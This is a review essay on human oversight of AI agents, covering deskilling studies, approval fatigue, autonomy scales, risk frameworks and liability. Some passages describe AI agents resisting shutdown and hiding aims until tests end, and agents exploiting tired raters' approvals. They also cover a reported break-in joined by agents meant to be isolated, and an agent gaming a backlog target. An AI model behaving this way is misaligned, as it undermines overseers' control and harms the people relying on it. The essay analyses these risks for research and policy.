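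*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish clinics that introduced an AI tool that marks possible polyps on the screen. The clinics used the tool on some days but not on others. The study compared colonoscopies done without the tool in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The 1,443 colonoscopies were done by 19 doctors, each of whom had done more than 2,000 in their career. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before the tool arrived and 22.4% after. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds ratio was 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

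But other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures nearly doubled. With the tool on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the 28.4% from before it arrived. A different mix of patients or a heavier workload could explain lower rates both with and without the tool, but so could a loss of skill that the tool only partly made up for.

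Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with a similar tool. They measured the share of patients in whom doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm. For experienced doctors, it was 28.3% before the tool and 27.2% after its removal, with an odds ratio of 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). Less experienced doctors did better while they had the tool, but their results afterwards were not significantly different from those before it. A lasting loss as large as the Polish one therefore looks unlikely, at least on this measure.

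Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. If so, the doctors may have kept their skill but been less attentive without the prompt they were used to. The Norwegian result is limited as a test because the tool did not help the experienced doctors detect more polyps, and they may never have relied on it enough to lose anything.

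Using AI may also keep people from learning a skill in the first place. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment in which 52 programmers were randomly assigned to learn an unfamiliar Python library with or without an AI assistant. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant averaged 50%, against 67% for the others, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.010), and they were not significantly faster at the tasks. The largest gap was on debugging, which people need to find mistakes in an AI's code. Most participants had programmed for at least seven years, so the assistant group missed out on knowledge of this library rather than of programming in general. The research was done at Anthropic, which had no commercial reason to want this result.

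How people used the assistant seems to matter a great deal. Shen and Tamkin sorted the AI users into six patterns. Average scores ranged from 65% to 86% in the three patterns where people asked for explanations or asked about concepts, and from 24% to 39% in the three where they left more of the thinking to the assistant. But participants chose their own approach, and the more curious ones may have learned more anyway.

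AI can also help people learn. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, in which access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later, and it was concentrated among people who had asked for explanations. The paper also cites trials with 1,222 people in which AI help lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mainly among those who had asked for solutions rather than hints. Shen and Tamkin gave their quiz immediately after the tasks, so they did not measure whether the gap lasts.

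For supervision, never learning a skill may be a more serious problem than losing it, because a rusty expert can practise what they once knew. In the small study by Dissanayake and colleagues, the seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent errors and the six beginners fixed 17%. Bainbridge's worry about the next generation of operators applies here, since most people who supervise coding agents today learned to program without them.

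### Tired approvals

Mitchell and colleagues combine these ideas in the claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent repeatedly asks for approval and produces more than anyone can read, so its user starts approving without looking. The longer this goes on, the less the user understands the work and the worse they become at judging it.

Training can make people's supervision of general-purpose AI agents less careful, a problem with no counterpart in a chemical plant. Developers commonly train models on human feedback, and may treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well. A tired user approves plans that are confident and easy to skim. Training on those approvals then favours agents that produce such plans, which makes careless approval more likely still. This can happen without anyone intending it, if training rewards approval and users sometimes approve poor work. Because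 training can exploit the human rater's weaknesses, this is an alignment problem as well as a problem of attention.

Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a possibility and have no measurements of it in a deployed system. Its strength depends on how much developers rely on users' approvals. Mitchell and colleagues also mention a shift towards training on feedback from AI models, which they see as another reason to doubt that human feedback can correct the models. That shift would also limit the damage that approvals from tired users can do.

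Their remedies include breaks, regular work without AI, and errors planted in the agent's output to test whether the reviewer is paying attention. Bainbridge thought it a mistake to make a computer fail more often on purpose, because operators would stop trusting it. But reviewers of AI agents may need to trust them somewhat less. If a visible failure sharpens attention for only one task, the planted errors would have to be frequent, which would use up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

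They consider the objection that the effects are modest and that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise while the plan is still unfolding. They also cite users who already report trouble staying engaged, and argue that agents are changing too fast for people to adapt.

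AI does differ from search engines, but this shows only that adapting will be harder. The users' reports are weak evidence of a lasting decline. Rapid change could make supervision easier or harder, since a better agent fails less often but its remaining failures may be harder to spot. Anthropic's figures on approvals and interruptions show that people change how they supervise, but not whether experienced users catch more mistakes. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people with more experience of AI agents did no better at fixing silent errors. Feedback did seem to help. After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their code had done, and the share of silent errors they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may explain some of that increase, but most people who use agents at work never get such feedback.

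## Autonomy as a source of danger, and who is in control and responsible

People miss many of an agent's mistakes even when they check its work, which is one reason to worry about agents that nobody checks. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should never build agents at the top of a five-level scale, which ranks them by how much of a program's course the AI model controls. At the first level, the program just prints the model's output. The model chooses between branches of the program at the second level, how to use a tool at the third, and whether to go on to another step at the fourth. At the fifth, it writes new code and runs it.

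Each higher level on this scale moves decisions from the user and developer to a model. Models sometimes make mistakes and can behave differently when given the same task, and an early mistake carries over into later steps. If each step has a 1% chance of an uncorrected error, a 50-step job goes wrong about 40% of the time. An agent with more control also tends to have more access. One that buys things needs access to a payment account, and could empty it. At the top level, an agent could write code that gets around its developer's safeguards. Mitchell and colleagues found no clear benefit unique to full autonomy, so they recommend agents that leave people some control.

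This argument rests on reasoning about how autonomy affects 14 values, not on accident rates. It draws on claims about agents from research, marketing and industry surveys. In this analysis, safety, privacy and security worsen as autonomy rises, while efficiency and a few other values could improve or worsen.

It isn't clear which agents the paper rules out. Its introduction defines a fully autonomous agent as one that can run its own code "beyond predefined constraints", an agent that few developers would defend building on purpose. But its scale only requires an agent to write and run new code, so a coding agent that writes and runs a ten-line script is fully autonomous, even if the user approves every line and the computer has no internet connection.

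### Goals as well as autonomy

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, are concerned with future agents that outperform people at almost everything. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers cannot specify exactly what they want. An instruction may have a reading nobody intended, or a system may learn a goal that fits its training but leads it astray later.
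2. Almost any goal is easier to achieve for a system that stays switched on and has more resources, so agents are likely to seek both.
3. Such an agent has reason to resist shutdown, and to hide this while people can still stop it.
4. As agents become more capable, they are more likely to succeed, and can do more damage if they do.
5. Nobody knows how likely this is, but it could be irreversible, so developers should find a safe method before building such agents.

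How dangerous autonomy is depends largely on whether agents come to seek their own survival. Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which AI models deceived people when it served a goal. These experiments show that such deception is possible, but not how often it would occur in ordinary use. An agent that plans only a few minutes ahead may have little reason to seek survival, and Bengio and colleagues list short planning horizons among the ways to reduce the risk.

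Bengio and colleagues think dangerous agency requires a combination of intelligence, goals and the means to act on the world. Their alternative, which they call Scientist AI, would keep the intelligence but have no goals and very few ways to act. One part would produce theories that explain the available data, and another would use them to estimate the probability that an answer is true. For instance, it could estimate how likely a command is to erase customer records. It could therefore check another system's actions and block those too likely to cause harm, though it would have to be at least as capable as the system it was checking. Bengio and colleagues concede that someone could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next, doing it, and feeding back the results.

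Reducing an agent's autonomy addresses only part of this argument. Requiring a user to approve each action gives the agent fewer ways to act, but doesn't change its goals or intelligence. Even a collaborator, level 2 on the scale by Feng and colleagues, could have the kind of goals that worry Bengio and colleagues.

### Risk ratings and company thresholds

Risk ratings for agents can treat autonomy as one factor among several. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, score agents from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, access to other systems, the sensitivity of the data and whether actions are reversible. They also assign one of Feng and colleagues' five levels. A single score of 3 puts an agent in the high-risk tier, and so does level 5 autonomy. These are five of their seven illustrative profiles:

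| Type of agent | Autonomy level | Average score | Dimensions scored 3 | Risk tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous agent | 5 | 2.33 | Autonomy, compounding over time, long-term memory, data sensitivity | High |
| Tool-using agent | 3 | 2.08 | System reach, routes by which data can leave | High |
| Decision support | 1–2 | 1.42 | Data sensitivity | High |
| Purchases and payments | 3 | 1.25 | None | Medium |
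| Knowledge assistant | 1–2 | 1.17 | None | Medium |

Decision support only advises, but it is rated high-risk because it may use regulated data such as medical records. An agent that makes payments gets a lower rating, apparently because of a scoring error. It scores 1 for its authority to act, which the rubric reserves for systems that only read or advise. "Full transaction execution authority" should score 3, which would make the agent high-risk too.

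Liu and colleagues use the highest score so that many low scores cannot cancel out one serious danger. But this puts four of the seven profiles in the top tier and none in the bottom one, so the tiers do little to help decide which agent to examine first.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, has no autonomy levels. One of its thresholds covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". The last condition concerns what a system could do, so a company can't avoid the threshold by assigning its model a lower autonomy level. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) discusses this danger under the heading "autonomy threat model", but much of its case for low risk concerns how well the models could act covertly, whether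 they are misaligned and what safeguards would catch.

Another threshold concerns AI that speeds up research. It is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly helped double the pace of progress in AI capabilities. The doubling can be observed or expected. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic announced in a share prospectus in November 2026 that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The day before, it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet it. The evaluator METR had studied the company's earlier models using internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR called the catastrophic risk from those models low but thought they might already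 have crossed the threshold in July. A company could meet the doubling criterion even if all its agents asked for approval at every step, because the criterion measures the pace of progress rather than autonomy.

### Systems that only advise

A system with little autonomy can still do a lot of harm. If a tool that only recommends drug doses has an error in its formula for children, and 200 doctors follow its advice, it may hurt more children than a single infusion pump that sets doses by itself with the same faulty formula. The doctors can catch doses that look wrong, but they are unlikely to catch wrong doses that look plausible. Bengio and colleagues extend the point to AI with harmful aims, which could act through its human operators even from an isolated computer.

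The claim that risk rises with autonomy is therefore more plausible for two versions of the same system with the same access and job. It doesn't follow that every advisory system is safer than every autonomous one.

Even if tools are safer than agents, they may not remain tools. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the independent writer Gwern Branwen responds to proposals to build only "tool AIs", which supply information and leave people to act on it. Gwern argues that having a person read and approve everything is slow and expensive, so companies that remove that person will outcompete those that don't. Gwern also expects agents to become more intelligent than tools, because a system that chooses which data to collect and how to use its computing time can learn more than one that waits for people to choose.

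The economic argument has held up fairly well, since chatbots have developed into agents and experienced users often let them run without approval. But ExxonMobil keeps some systems less autonomous than they could be, because certain mistakes underground are irreversible. Competition probably favours autonomy most where mistakes do little harm or the harm falls on others.

Bengio and colleagues agree that competition selects for more autonomous AI, and see global coordination as the only way out. But they dispute that scientific progress needs agents. Their proposed system could help design experiments by predicting the results, without having any goal of its own. The system is still a research plan, and a company that wants an advantage next year may not wait for it.

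### When an agent exceeds its level

A more basic problem for autonomy levels is that a misaligned agent may not stay at its assigned level. A level records the autonomy a system is assigned, as the SAE rule for cars makes explicit, and cruise control cannot raise its own level. The software around an agent enforces some of its limits. For example, an agent can't send email if nobody has given it an account. Other limits depend on the agent's own behaviour, such as an instruction to ask before doing anything consequential. The agent has to recognise that an action is consequential and then ask, and it may not ask if it is pursuing a different goal.

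METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated, and that hundreds had joined a break-in at another company. No level of automation that a developer assigns in advance would have described what those agents did.

Testing is a limited safeguard because an agent that is hiding its aims has a strong reason to stay at its autonomy level until the test is over. The autonomy certificates that Feng and colleagues propose have this weakness, since they depend on how an agent behaves when an outside body examines it. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that AI may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate tests.

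Limits on access work regardless of what the agent is trying to do. If it shops with a prepaid card that holds €500, it cannot spend more than that. In the session of 200 actions, an account without permission to delete tables would have protected the customer data even from an agent that never asked for approval. Anthropic's policy includes measures of this kind, such as dividing up internal systems and reviewing code to give an AI model fewer opportunities for sabotage.

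These limits help, but each covers only one kind of harm. The prepaid card caps the agent's spending but doesn't stop it from giving the user's address to a fraudulent shop. Barriers can also fail, as those around OpenAI's agents did. And an agent can cause harm through its assigned work. A coding agent with no access to a company's servers can still write a faulty program, which an engineer then installs on all of them. It therefore makes sense to consider first what an agent could do if it ignored every instruction, and then decide how often it should ask for approval.

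### Blaming the supervisor

Walter Huang died in March 2018 when his Tesla, driving on Autopilot, hit a highway barrier in California. Tesla denied responsibility, saying the crash could only have happened if Huang was not paying attention despite the car's warnings. Federal investigators later concluded that a phone game had probably distracted Huang, but also faulted Tesla for monitoring drivers' attention poorly.

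Canellas and Haga argue, contrary to Tesla's defence, that watching the road is not a job a Level 2 driver can do, and that this matters for liability. A designer may be liable for leaving out a precaution if scientists already knew that doing so leads to accidents of that kind. Researchers have known since the 1950s that people are bad at monitoring machines. Canellas and Haga compare Level 2 driving to a two-person assignment in which only one person has the instructions. The other may have to finish the work at any moment without warning, and takes all the blame if it goes wrong.

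This is a strong argument against blaming only the driver, but a weaker one for putting all the blame on the manufacturer. Attention fades even when people try to stay alert, but a driver playing a phone game isn't trying. In 2025, a Florida jury assigned a third of the blame for another fatal Autopilot crash to Tesla and two-thirds to the driver.

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human operator absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the system and its maker. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where much of the blame fell on operators whose control panel had misled them. An office worker who approves 150 of an agent's requests a day could easily end up in the same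 position.

### A human in the loop

A nominal supervisor can also make it easier to adopt a bad system. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies and argues that they assume, against the evidence, that people can oversee the algorithms effectively. A benefits office could buy software that often wrongly flags people for fraud and answer critics by pointing out that a caseworker signs every decision. If the caseworker almost never disagrees with the software, the signature mainly protects the office from criticism.

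*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares talk of a "human in the loop" to greenwashing. The phrase suits a remote-controlled robot, where information flows to the operator and instructions flow back. A loan decision usually has no such loop, and the phrase leaves unclear what the person can see, when they can intervene and whether intervening makes any difference.

Companies can benefit legally from this vagueness. Wilson and colleagues point out that some protections in EU data protection law apply only to decisions based "solely on automated processing", so a company may escape them by adding a person to the process. The EU's highest court narrowed this gap in 2023, when it ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily.

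Wilson and colleagues also cite a review of more than a hundred studies, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision tasks, while people and AI did better together at creating things. Combinations also did worse when the AI alone was better than the people. Wilson and colleagues suggest that better models may therefore lead to worse outcomes, but the review doesn't establish this because it compares each pair with its stronger member. If a better model lowers the AI's error rate from 10% to 4% and the pair's from 12% to 7%, the pair makes fewer mistakes than before, even though it has fallen further behind the AI. The review is better evidence that adding a person doesn't automatically make decisions more accurate.

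### The case for stating roles

The best reason to keep stated roles, despite the objections, is that without them everyone involved in a failure can blame someone else. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, guard against trusting it too much, override its output and stop it. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. A bank is therefore at fault if it assigns oversight to a temp who isn't allowed to overrule the system, and the provider is at fault if it built the system with no way to stop it.

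Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone this to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. It covers only high-risk systems, so it will not apply to many everyday uses of agents. It requires that people be able to oversee a system, but does not require evidence that they catch its mistakes. Green would require government agencies to produce that evidence and submit it to public review before they adopt an algorithm.

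An autonomy level does less than Article 14 to allocate duties. It can identify someone as the "approver" who gives permission without specifying whether they have the time, knowledge or authority to refuse.

### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a different test in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). It has two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system's behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts.
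- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and recognises their own moral responsibility for the outcome.

Imagine a housing company that uses an agent to manage tenants' repair requests. A clerk tells it to get the backlog below 50 by Friday. The agent asks the clerk to approve closing 80 requests as duplicates, and the clerk reads its summary and agrees. One of the 80 is a tenant's only report of a smell of gas.

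The agent did what the clerk had literally asked, but it fails the tracking condition. The company wanted a shorter backlog because tenants needed repairs, and the agent responded only to the number. The tracing condition fails because the relevant knowledge is spread across three parties:

| Party | What they know | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Agents with a numerical target may take shortcuts | Warn its customers |
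| Housing company | The agent can propose closing any request, even a safety report | Reserve safety reports for a trained manager |
| Clerk | The backlog must shrink, and the summary looks reasonable | Read the requests before approving |

Suppose the developer now explains the problem to the company, which blocks the agent from closing safety reports and gives them to a repairs manager who knows how the agent can fail. The tracing condition then holds for those reports. For the other requests, the agent may still try to raise the number it closes, so the company should also have it count finished repairs instead. These changes leave the agent at level 4.

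Neither condition requires frequent approvals. An agent that worked overnight with nobody watching could meet both, if it responded to the actual state of the repairs and the manager who set it up understood the risks. Tracking is hard to check because an agent may seem to respond to the right reasons in every test and still be responding to something else. A company would have to solve much of the alignment problem to establish it.

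Courts can still decide who pays without settling these questions. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.
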